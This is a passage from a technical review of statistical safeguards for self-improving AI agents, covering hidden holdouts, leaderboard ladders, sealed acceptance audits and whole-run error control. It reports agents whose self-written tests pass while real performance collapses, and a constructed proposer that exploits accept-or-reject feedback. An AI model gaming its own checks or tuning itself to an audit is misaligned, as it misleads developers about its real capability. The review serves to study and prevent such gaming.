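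To keep m answers within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, the hidden set needs a number of items proportional to ln(m/β)/τ², multiplied by a factor that grows roughly as √B, where B is the maximum number of queries that may reveal overfitting. The total number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The number that do can grow only with about the square of the set's size, which is the limit *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives for the method.

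In the simulation described earlier, an ordinary reused holdout set greatly overstated a classifier's accuracy on random labels. Thresholdout, with 10,000 hidden items and a threshold of 4 percentage points, estimated the accuracy to within about 4 points of the true 50%.

Most coding benchmarks are too small for this guarantee. With 80 queries, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% risk, ln(m/β)/τ² is about 2,950. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies this figure, but even with a constant of 1, the test would need about six times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified has. A self-modifying agent might also use up the budget quickly, because its proposer studies the search tasks and may often produce candidates that do better on them than on the hidden tasks.

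### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is easier than scoring every submission accurately. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this purpose. It compares each submission's score with the last score it released. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

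Suppose the step is 2 points and the current best is 50%. Submissions that score 43% and 51.5% both get the answer 50%. A submission that scores 52.7% gets the answer 52%, which becomes the new best.

Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the released score can rise only about 1/η times. All the feedback can be reconstructed from when each rise happened and what the new score was. For k submissions, recording this takes at most about (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits, and M is 2 to that power. A smaller step makes the released scores more precise but reveals more. With the best choice of η, the error grows in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √(k/n).

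The Ladder therefore works well with many submissions, but its guarantee is weak for test sets of moderate size. With 80 submissions and 5,000 items, the counting argument guarantees accuracy only to within about 19 points, even with the best step size.

The method does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that has no fixed step and releases a score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired difference. They attacked it with the majority vote described earlier, but used only the sheets that set new records. The error in the released score was no larger than that of the luckiest random sheet. Even with no minimum step, only six or seven of 400 random sheets would set a record, so the attacker has few useful sheets to combine.

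Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions. The new rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with only a few changes of place among the top ten.

Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* describes a stronger attack. An attacker who knows the answers to some easy items can deliberately get them wrong at first, then correct a few with each new answer sheet. The score keeps rising, so the Ladder keeps releasing information about the other items. In simulations, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the attack. That is 4.7 percentage points on a test of 4,000 items but 30 on a test of 100, which is far too much for detecting the small improvements a self-modification loop looks for.

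Mittal and Gupta compared several kinds of feedback by attacking a hidden set of 200 items with 8,000 adaptive queries. With exact scores, the attack produced large false gains in all 20 runs. It failed in every run when they used a ladder mechanism, rounded the scores, released a score only once or scored each query on a fresh subsample. A larger hidden set also stopped the attack, even with exact scores. It succeeded in every run with up to 800 items and in none with 3,200 or more.

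With the ladder, rounding and a single release, the gap between apparent and real progress was exactly zero. The attacker probably received no usable signal, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether an honest search could still make progress with such feedback.

### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues tested a ladder that releases no scores. After each submission, the agent learns only whether its model beat the best validation score so far, by any margin. Before the run, the developers limit the number of queries and the number of improvements, and the run ends when it reaches either limit.

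The first query always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. The model behind the j-th improvement depends on the validation set only through the timing of the first j improvements. If T is the maximum number of queries, the j − 1 improvements after the first can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 queries, so there are "T − 1 choose j − 1" possible histories.

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements, and divided a 5% risk equally among the seven. The first improvement has one possible history, and the seventh has 49 choose 6, or about 14 million. With 5,000 validation items, the bounds are

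first improvement: √(ln(2 × 7/0.05)/10,000) = 2.4 points

seventh improvement: √(ln(2 × 14,000,000 × 7/0.05)/10,000) = 4.7 points

If the agent had seen 50 exact scores, the same counting would give about 21 points. The guarantee no longer holds if developers choose the limits after seeing the results to make the bound look better.

A sharper inequality gives a narrower confidence interval when accuracy is high, because scores near 100% vary less. For the final CIFAR-10 model, which classified 94% of validation images correctly, it narrowed the interval from 4.7 points on each side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points, well inside the intervals.

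The table applies the simpler formula, with the same limits on queries and improvements, to sets of other sizes.

| Hidden tasks | First improvement (points) | Seventh improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.9 | 23.5 |
| 500 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

This guarantee does very little for a typical self-modifying coding agent, which has at most a few hundred selection tasks. Restricting feedback also doesn't correct for the winning candidate's luck, which can inflate scores badly even when the proposer never sees the selection items, as in Hu and Tang's loops.

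### What restricted feedback costs the search

Bertran and colleagues found that their research agent did no worse on held-out data when it received only one bit per query instead of an exact score. They ran it three times with each kind of feedback on each of eight datasets, and the one-bit runs matched or slightly beat the exact-score runs on all eight. They suggest that the agent mostly chooses between strategies that differ enough for a yes or no to suffice.

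Three runs could easily miss a small loss. These agents also had large training sets, where they could have measured finer differences. An agent fixing its own code may need to know why it failed as well as whether it improved.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested detailed feedback in 50 text-based games, where a program checked each answer and a model had at most four calls to get it right. Feedback that gave the location of the error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 42 to 44 percentage points over raw error messages. Most of the gain came from listing the alternatives. Feedback this detailed would reveal a hidden test's answers, so it should come from the search tasks instead.

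### Agents that write their own tests

Some agents write the tests used to decide whether to keep their changes. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents on Atari video games. The agent edits one file that plays the game and another that tests the player. Each run starts with a weak player and lasts ten rounds. In each round, a language model reads the code, the test results and any earlier accept-or-reject decisions, then submits new versions of both files.

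A separate evaluation, which the agent never sees, measures how well the final player performs. It averages the game score over six complete episodes on each of five random seeds. It also changes how the game behaves, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous move.

Guo and colleagues first ran seven models on five games with no outside check. Every final player scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, and many scored 1.00, yet 15 of the 35 did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's Seaquest player, for example, passed all the agent's tests but scored 0 in the real game, where random play scores 68.

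Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its player passed nearly all its own tests throughout.

A short calculation shows when evidence from inside the loop must fail. Suppose an acceptance rule wrongly rejects a fraction α of sound candidates and wrongly accepts a fraction β of harmful ones. It then accepts 1 − α of the sound candidates and β of the harmful ones. These two rates can differ by no more than TV, the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event that the rule can observe. Therefore

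α + β ≥ 1 − TV

If the total variation distance between the test results of sound and harmful candidates is only 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%. Some self-written tests may still separate sound changes from harmful ones well. An outside test helps to the extent that it makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

### How SEAL decides what to keep

Guo and colleagues' remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), lets the agent keep its own tests but adds a hidden audit before each change takes effect. It has four design conditions:

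- The developers fix the audit's tasks and playing conditions, so the agent cannot choose easier ones.
- The agent cannot see the audit's tasks, conditions or scores.
- The agent receives only one bit of feedback, accept or reject.
- If the audit finds a clear loss of performance, the system keeps the whole incumbent, including its tests.

The audit is also separate from the evaluation that measures final performance. If the incumbent's audit score is b and the candidate's is c, SEAL accepts the candidate when

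c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

The slack, the amount subtracted from b, is the larger of a fraction ρ of the incumbent's score and a fixed minimum δ_min. It keeps a little bad luck on the audit from blocking a sound change.

SEAL also lets through changes that do not help, so it permits false promotions by design. Small losses can accumulate because SEAL compares each candidate only with the current incumbent. If ρ were 10%, ten successive candidates that each scored 10% lower than the last could all pass, leaving about 35% of the original score. Comparing candidates with the best audit score so far would prevent this drift.

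### Breakout with and without the sealed audit

The most complete comparison used Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5. The table shows average final scores over three runs. The figure after ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs' scores.

| Model | No protection | SEAL | Audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
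| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL's average was higher than the unprotected average for all six models. The ranges are wide, and the two conditions are clearly separated only for Gemini and Kimi, but six results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. On three other games, SEAL's average was higher in 9 of 12 comparisons, equal in 2 and slightly lower in 1.

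Guo and colleagues also tried two rules that constrained only the agent's own tests. One checked that the agent had not weakened them, and the other required the player to beat a trivial baseline. For four of the six models, each rule did worse than no protection.

It is less clear how much of SEAL's benefit comes from the hidden audit. A third alternative used the agent's own tests to accept or reject each change and restored the incumbent after a rejection. In the main experiment, it did little better overall than no protection. But that experiment did not equalise the number of candidates, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with equal numbers, using four models. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with self-written tests and restoration, and 15.4 with SEAL, so most of the improvement came without a hidden audit. The best scores during the runs were similar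 in all three conditions, so the main benefit was that agents no longer overwrote good players.

### Revealing the audit scores

The last column of the table shows results for a variant of SEAL that tested whether secrecy matters. The variant used the same audit but also showed the agent the numerical scores after a rejection. SEAL's average was higher than the variant's for five models and identical for DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues conclude that confidentiality is an important part of the design.

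The evidence for this is weak. The ranges overlap for every model, and most of SEAL's advantage over revealed scores comes from Doubao, whose SEAL runs varied widely. Doubao's average was 22.4 points higher with SEAL than with revealed scores, while the other five models' averages were 2.9 points higher on average.

A ten-round run also gives the agent few scores to exploit, so harm from revealing them might appear only in longer runs. The final game scores also don't show why performance fell. Agents could have tuned their players to the audit, in which case their audit scores would have risen without their real play improving. Seeing the scores could also have distracted them into writing worse players without any overfitting. The theory supports keeping the scores secret more strongly than this experiment does, and secrecy did not appear to hurt the search.

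A system can accept a harmful change even when the audit is secret. In a longer SEAL run on Breakout with DeepSeek, the second accepted change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL rejected all 19 later candidates. Their audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0, so most of those rejections were probably correct, but the real score never recovered.

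Each accept-or-reject decision also reveals something about the audit, and SEAL's rule does not account for this. Sun and colleagues also use accept-or-reject feedback, but they add an error budget that covers every possible history of decisions.

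## Acceptance rules that control error over a whole run

Most loops use greedy acceptance, which keeps a candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent. SEAL is looser because it also allows small drops in score. A stricter rule keeps a candidate only if a useless change would rarely score as well. Developers can apply that standard to each candidate separately or to the whole run, and the whole-run standard requires far more evidence.

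### The paired sign test

Tasks that both versions pass or both fail carry no information about which version is better. The paired sign test therefore counts only the disagreements. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each disagreement with a probability of at most one half. For a candidate that wins W of M disagreements, the p-value is

p = probability of at least W heads in M tosses of a fair coin

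The rule accepts the candidate if p is no larger than a chosen error level, such as 5%. The calculation is exact, so it works even on small sets of tasks.

The candidate in the earlier example won 12 of 20 disagreements on 100 tasks, which gives a p-value of 0.25. To pass at the 5% level, it would have needed 15 wins, a measured gain of 10 points. The 5% guarantee applies to a single candidate chosen and designed without using these tasks.

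A Bonferroni split extends the guarantee to many candidates. In the earlier example with 80 comparisons, it sets the level for each comparison at about 0.06%, so a candidate must win at least 18 of 20 disagreements, a measured gain of 16 points. Real improvements seldom reach that threshold. A candidate with a true gain of 4 points wins about 60% of its disagreements, so it wins at least 15 of 20 about 13% of the time and at least 18 about 0.4% of the time. The split also does not correct for adaptive reuse.

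### PACE

The sign test requires developers to fix the number of tasks in advance. If they check the p-value after every task and stop as soon as it drops below 5%, they will accept useless candidates more than 5% of the time. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. The program starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate at each disagreement. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The program accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error level of 5%, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

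If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the program checks it. A clearly better candidate can pass quickly, since eight straight wins are enough.

The fixed stake makes small gains hard to detect. One loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. If two versions disagree on a fifth of tasks, a 63% win rate corresponds to a true gain of about 5 percentage points. A candidate with a smaller gain will usually fail however many tasks are available. Smaller stakes would make small gains easier to detect but would slow decisions on large ones.

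PACE limits the error for each candidate but not for the whole run, so a loop that tests 80 useless candidates could accept up to four on average. The guarantee also assumes fresh tasks for each candidate, and Shawn treats the effect of reusing tasks as an empirical question.

The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own prompts, with a reused selection set of 40 tasks. In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance and PACE both gained 57 points, but greedy acceptance made 3.4 changes per run, while PACE made only the right one. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well, so betting had little advantage in these runs beyond saving evaluations by stopping early. When the available gain was only 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all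 18 and PACE gained 14.

In other runs, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE averaged less than one. Shawn used 120 separate tasks to check the greedy changes and classed 72 to 100% of them as false. That is too few tasks to distinguish a gain of a point or two from no gain, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference in the number of changes is clear. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in exploratory runs, but not in their pre-registered ones.

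### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the original Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of even one false promotion in a run. Their rule divides a total error budget δ among the tests. A Bonferroni split needs to know the number of tests in advance, but a shrinking series of levels does not. One choice gives the k-th test a level of

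αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

These levels never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts, because 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … = 1. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of at least one false promotion is therefore at most 5%. The proposer may use all earlier results when it writes a candidate.

For this to hold, each test must be valid given everything that happened before it. Using fresh tasks for every test satisfies this condition. Wu and colleagues also allow a large fixed pool, if the test program freezes the candidate before drawing tasks from the pool at random, with replacement. The test is then valid for performance on the pool, but the guarantee does not extend to new tasks, because a candidate can perform better on the pool by overfitting it. The system must also be unable to alter the test program or reset the budget,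 for instance by restarting the run.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained copies of the current model with three different learning rates, chose the best on development images, and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a confirmation pool. The first candidate won 3,941 disagreements and lost 954, so the program accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but it won 401 disagreements and lost 405, so the program rejected it. On separate images, the accepted model scored 77.4%, up from 65.4% for the original, and the rejected one was only 0.04 points better than its parent. Both decisions look sensible, but two are too few to show how often the rule errs over a long run.

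In simulations of 40 rounds, the rule made a false promotion in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3 to 4% when each candidate was tested separately at the 5% level. But its final systems were worse in all four settings because it also rejected more real improvements. Nearly all of the false promotions it prevented involved changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. For one modest improvement, the chance of acceptance within 512 observations was 29% at the 5% level and under 5% at the rule's level for the tenth test. No test at that level could have accepted the improvement more than 15% of the time with the same data.

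### How REUSE counts histories

REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, controls the same whole-run risk while using one selection set throughout. It also covers all three sources of error described earlier. A round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes K candidates, using development data and the earlier decisions.
2. A separate program compares each candidate with the incumbent on the selection set and calculates the sign test's p-value.
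3. A candidate passes if its p-value is no larger than half of the error share for that comparison. If several pass, the program accepts the one with the largest measured gain.
4. The program uses the other half of the error share to calculate a lower limit on the accepted candidate's true gain.
5. The proposer learns which candidate won, or that none did, and nothing else.

The selection set can therefore influence later candidates only through the history of decisions. As in the earlier counting argument for restricted feedback, this makes an ordinary sign test valid for the candidates that follow any particular history. Nobody knows in advance which history will occur, so REUSE reserves some of the error budget for every comparison that could arise in any possible history.

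Suppose the loop has accepted a changes before round t. Those acceptances could have fallen in any a of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. That makes (t − 1 choose a) × K^a possible histories, each followed by K new comparisons. The share for one comparison is

error share = α / [t(t + 1) × (a + 1)(a + 2) × (t − 1 choose a) × K^(a + 1)]

The factors t(t + 1) and (a + 1)(a + 2) spread the budget over an unlimited number of rounds and acceptances, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine. The remaining factors divide it equally among the possible comparisons. The shares sum to at most α.

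Take an α of 5% and a loop that has reached round 10 with two accepted changes and 8 candidates per round. There are 36 ways to place two acceptances in nine rounds and 64 ways to choose the winners, so there are 2,304 histories and 18,432 possible comparisons. The share is

0.05/(110 × 12 × 18,432) ≈ 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion.

### What REUSE guarantees

With a probability of at least 1 − α, every change that REUSE accepts during the run is a real improvement. This guarantee requires that the selection set be a random sample from the population of tasks, drawn independently of everything that shaped the search, and that the proposer receive no information about the set except the decisions. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds for any strategy the proposer uses, even if it deliberately tries to exploit the feedback.

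The lower limits from step 4 also guarantee a minimum improvement. Suppose the data support the conclusion that a candidate wins at least 60% of disagreements, and that the two versions disagree on at least 8% of tasks. The candidate then loses at most 40% of disagreements, so its true gain is at least (0.6 − 0.4) × 8 = 1.6 percentage points. REUSE calculates a limit of this kind and another from a general inequality, and keeps the larger. It adds each positive limit to a running total. With the same overall probability, the true gain since the start of the run is at least that total.

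The total is conservative because it subtracts a margin for error for every accepted change. Sun and colleagues therefore also compare the current system directly with the starting one, which requires only one margin and uses a separate error budget.

An error share of 2 in a billion is less prohibitive than it looks, because the required gain depends on its logarithm. For versions that disagree on a fraction q of n tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

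√(2q × ln(2/share)/n)

With a disagreement rate of 10%, the case above requires a gain of about 4.5 points on 2,000 tasks and 2.0 points on 10,000. With an error share of 5%, the required gain on 2,000 tasks would be 1.9 points, so all the extra protection multiplies it by about 2.4.

Candidates need larger gains to pass on small benchmarks. At the same disagreement rate, two versions differ on about 50 of 500 tasks, and the candidate must win 46 of them, a measured gain of 8.4 points. On 200 tasks they differ on about 20. A useless change has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning all 20, which is still too high for the acceptance rule, so no candidate with this disagreement rate could pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 tasks per agent.

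Some of this severity is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that attaches an irrelevant feature to each of a series of small, real improvements. Each improvement is sized so that the loop accepts the candidate only when the selection set happens to favour its feature. After many acceptances, the proposer combines the favoured features in a candidate with no real gain, which scores well for the same reason as the majority vote on a leaderboard. A rule that accepts candidates above a fixed threshold cannot block this attack unless it raises the threshold as acceptances accumulate, at about the rate REUSE does. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not cover every rule for pass-or-fail tasks.

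### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the kind of forest on a patch of land from its elevation, soil and similar measurements. In each of 200 rounds, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's settings. They ran each rule 30 times with a selection set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with one of 10,000. They measured held-out gains on a further 50,000 examples and counted a promotion as false if its held-out gain was zero or less.

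| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Final held-out gain (points) | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Final held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of 8 | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| 5% test of each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni split | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions and matched the greedy loop's final gain. The greedy loop's false promotions did little lasting damage, since the worst lowered accuracy by 0.89 points and later changes made up the loss. Greedy acceptance also overstated its total gain by only 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and 0.15 with 10,000.

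REUSE did much better than the Bonferroni split with 2,000 examples because the two loops searched differently. The result is surprising because, with eight candidates per round, REUSE's error shares soon become far smaller than Bonferroni's. However, the REUSE loop first screened changes on 20,000 development examples, built up a draft, and tested only one candidate at a time on the selection set. In ten further runs with the same settings, it used the selection set about four times per run. The error share for a fourth test after two acceptances is about 7 in 100,000, half of which goes to the sign test, so REUSE's standard was close to the Bonferroni level of 3 in 100,000. Its accepted changes were also large, with an average real gain of 2.2 points compared with 0.5 for greedy acceptance. The Bonferroni loop had to find improvements of that size in a single edit.

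A variant of REUSE that used the selection set in every round accepted only one change per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. Much of the method's success here therefore comes from the large development set and the infrequent tests.

The test itself still rejected useless candidates when Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and loosened the screening. Nine such candidates reached the selection set across ten runs, and REUSE rejected them all. The same loop without the test made six false promotions, although its final gains were similar.

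The lower limits held in every run but were well below the real gains. With 2,000 examples, the limit from the running total averaged 0.92 points and the limit from the direct comparison averaged 3.10, while the real gain was 7.02. With 10,000 examples, the limits averaged 2.67 and 5.33, while the real gain was 7.19.

Covertype is a classification dataset, not an agent benchmark. A classifier can process thousands of examples in seconds and gives the same answers each time. The proposer could also change only a short list of settings. A coding agent takes far more time and compute to test, and its results vary more between runs.

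### Whether stricter rules produce better systems

Hu and Tang tested acceptance rules on language models that rewrite their own instructions, as part of the pre-registered study described earlier. They compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives:

- a paired sign test at the 5% level
- select-then-confirm, which picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it if it also beats the incumbent on the other half
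- a Bayesian rule, which combines each measured gain with results from pilot runs to estimate the true gain, and accepts a candidate if both the estimate and the measured gain are positive

The table combines the four settings in the study, with eight runs of each. A change counts as harmful if it lowered the held-out score, and the gains are averages at the end of the run.

| Rule | Harmful changes, 16 items | Held-out gain (points) | Harmful changes, 64 items | Held-out gain (points) |
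|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 of 69 | 7.2 | 34 of 111 | 9.3 |
| Sign test at 5% | 0 of 3 | 2.0 | 5 of 28 | 7.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 5 of 31 | 5.6 | 16 of 60 | 8.6 |
| Bayesian rule | 15 of 50 | 5.0 | 25 of 82 | 8.1 |

Every alternative to greedy acceptance accepted fewer harmful changes, but none produced a better system on average. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% confidence interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above). Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On question classification, the sign test missed most of the available improvement, ending 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one.

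The size of the selection set explains much of this. With 16 items, a candidate can pass the sign test only if it wins at least five more disagreements than it loses, a measured gain of 31 points. PACE needs a margin of at least eight, so Hu and Tang tried it only on isolated decisions. With 64 items, the sign test accepted far more changes and came within 1.6 points of greedy acceptance. The gap also shrank with more data on Covertype, where the Bonferroni split was 4.7 points behind greedy acceptance with 2,000 examples and 0.3 behind with 10,000.

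The rules also have different aims. A test that limits false promotions uses the same standard whether proposals are usually good or usually bad. A rule for getting the best system should consider which errors are likely and how much they cost. In Hu and Tang's selection model, if the candidates share no error, the best rule for a single round accepts a measured gain above

−μ × e²/s²

where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s is the spread of true effects and e is the standard deviation of the noise. Greedy acceptance is therefore the best rule when proposals are neutral on average. If the average proposal lowers the score by 3 points, the spread is 2 points and the noise is 3.16, the threshold is 7.5 points. If proposals usually help, as the first rewrites for question classification did, the threshold is below zero and a 5% test throws away good changes.

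This formula assumes fresh tasks and a known distribution of effects, and it accounts for only the next round. On reused tasks, lock-in may already act as a margin, so adding another could do more harm than good. The Bayesian rule's poor results suggest that these conditions matter in practice. It did worst on mathematics, where its estimates came from a single pilot run.

Strict rules did better in a newer comparison. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a rule called TRUST that limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. One mistake among many accepted changes is a small share, so the rule can relax its standard as it accepts more changes. They tested it on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two models, 200 validation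 tasks and five runs of 30 rounds in each setting.

TRUST's held-out gain averaged 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for greedy acceptance and 22.4 for PACE. TRUST finished ahead of greedy acceptance in four of the six settings and behind it in two, so its 1.2-point average lead is weak evidence that it produces better systems. It was clearly steadier, since its largest drop from an earlier high averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for greedy acceptance. About 46% of the changes accepted by the greedy loop failed to improve the held-out score, compared with 3% for TRUST and 1% for PACE. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's rule accepted only three changes between them in 60 runs.

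The guarantee behind TRUST is much weaker than the one behind REUSE. With the experiment's settings, it ensures that, in expectation, at most 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 points or more. It also assumes that reusing a task inflates a bad candidate's measured gain by no more than 2 points on average. Gao and colleagues chose this limit rather than measuring it, and they leave open how to estimate it from data.

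If developers want the best final system and have 50 or 100 tasks, greedy acceptance is hard to beat, and a separate final test can measure that system's performance. Strict control makes more sense when each accepted change has lasting consequences, for instance because later training starts from it, but it requires thousands of tasks or large improvements. Developers can get larger improvements by combining several edits into one candidate before testing it, as the REUSE loop did on Covertype. The guarantee then covers the combination, which may still include edits that made the system worse.

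## Running a sealed final audit

Developers need a sealed final audit to get an unbiased measure of the system a loop produced, whichever acceptance rule the loop uses. Most of the work comes before the test, because developers who make a choice after seeing results can pick the option that favours the final version.

### Writing down the plan

The audit plan starts by stating the claim to be tested. Chen and colleagues distinguish claims about a product, such as that the final system beats the starting one, from claims about a process, such as that the loop reliably produces gains. An audit of one final system supports only a product claim. To show that a loop is reliable, developers have to rerun the whole loop from the same start at least twice and audit each result. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' review, 22% did this. Testing one evolved agent with several random seeds doesn't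 show that the loop is reliable, because every result comes from the same search.

The plan also fixes the metric and the analysis. Developers who choose the pass rate on a single attempt cannot later count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, a switch that made some gains on Terminal-Bench look larger. They should also decide in advance which version counts as final, how many tasks to use, and how to score crashes and timeouts. If some tasks turn out to be faulty, the person who removes them should not know which version passed them.

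### Freezing both versions

Developers then freeze everything that could affect a score, including the model, prompts, memory, tools, code, sampling settings, and limits on time and money. If a self-modifying system can still edit its memory or code during the audit, it can learn from the early tasks and attempt the later ones as a different system. Developers prevent this by restoring the same frozen copy before each task.

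Both versions should have the same allowance. For example, Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, gives each model one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per problem when testing them on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The software around the model, or scaffold, matters too. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning benchmarks, tests some models both with a minimal scaffold and with one that uses the provider's own tools for managing long conversations, and reports the two scores separately. Its policy limits each run to $10,000, but *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives a cost of about $26,000 for that model's score of 62.7% with the minimal scaffold.

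The audit should test the starting version again instead of reusing an older score, because the provider may have updated the model since that score was recorded, or the machines may now be slower. Running the starting and final versions on each task at about the same time keeps such changes out of the comparison.

### How many tasks an audit needs

The standard error of a paired gain is √((q − d²)/n), where q is the disagreement rate, d the true gain and n the number of tasks. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a measured gain is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gain of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of passing (80% power), the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80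 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (q − d²)/d²

With a 10% disagreement rate, detecting a 5-point gain requires 306 tasks and detecting a 3-point gain requires 864. The table lists task counts rounded to the nearest ten.

| True gain (points) | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 150 | 230 |
| 5 | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 3 | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
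| 2 | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Developers can estimate the disagreement rate by comparing the two versions on the selection set. They should allow for a higher rate in the audit and plan for more tasks if many come from the same few projects.

Large gains are much easier to detect. If a system really improved by 30 points, as the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared to on SWE-bench, and its old and new versions got different results on 40% of tasks, 27 tasks would be enough to show that the gain was not zero. Measuring the gain to within 5 points either way would take about 480 tasks.

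### Reporting the gain

Suppose the two versions disagree on 31 of 306 tasks, and the final version wins 23 of them. The gain is 15 tasks, or 4.9 points, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 8.4. Also reporting the wins and losses lets readers check the calculation.

If the final version had won 18 of the 31, the gain would be 1.6 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 5.2. That would not show the loop had failed, because the interval still includes the 5-point gain the audit was designed to detect. Even an audit with 80% power to detect a gain of that size misses it one time in five.

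Developers should publish the audit result whatever it shows. If they publish only favourable results, readers will see a sample skewed towards lucky ones. ARC Prize's policy does not let sponsors withhold or delay results, and when a model is tested before its public release, ARC Prize publishes the score within 30 days of that release. But a developer could have several versions tested and release only the best, and the policy sets no deadline for publishing the scores of the unreleased versions.

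### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

One attempt per task is enough for a valid interval even though agents' results vary between attempts, because the disagreements between the two versions already reflect this variation.

In the 306-task audit, the standard error is 1.8 points with one attempt per task. If inconsistency between attempts at the same task causes half of the variance, five attempts per task reduce the standard error to 1.4, and more attempts can't reduce it below about 1.3. About 510 tasks with one attempt each would also reach 1.4, with a third as many runs. Developers who can get new tasks should therefore spend computing time on those rather than on repeated attempts.

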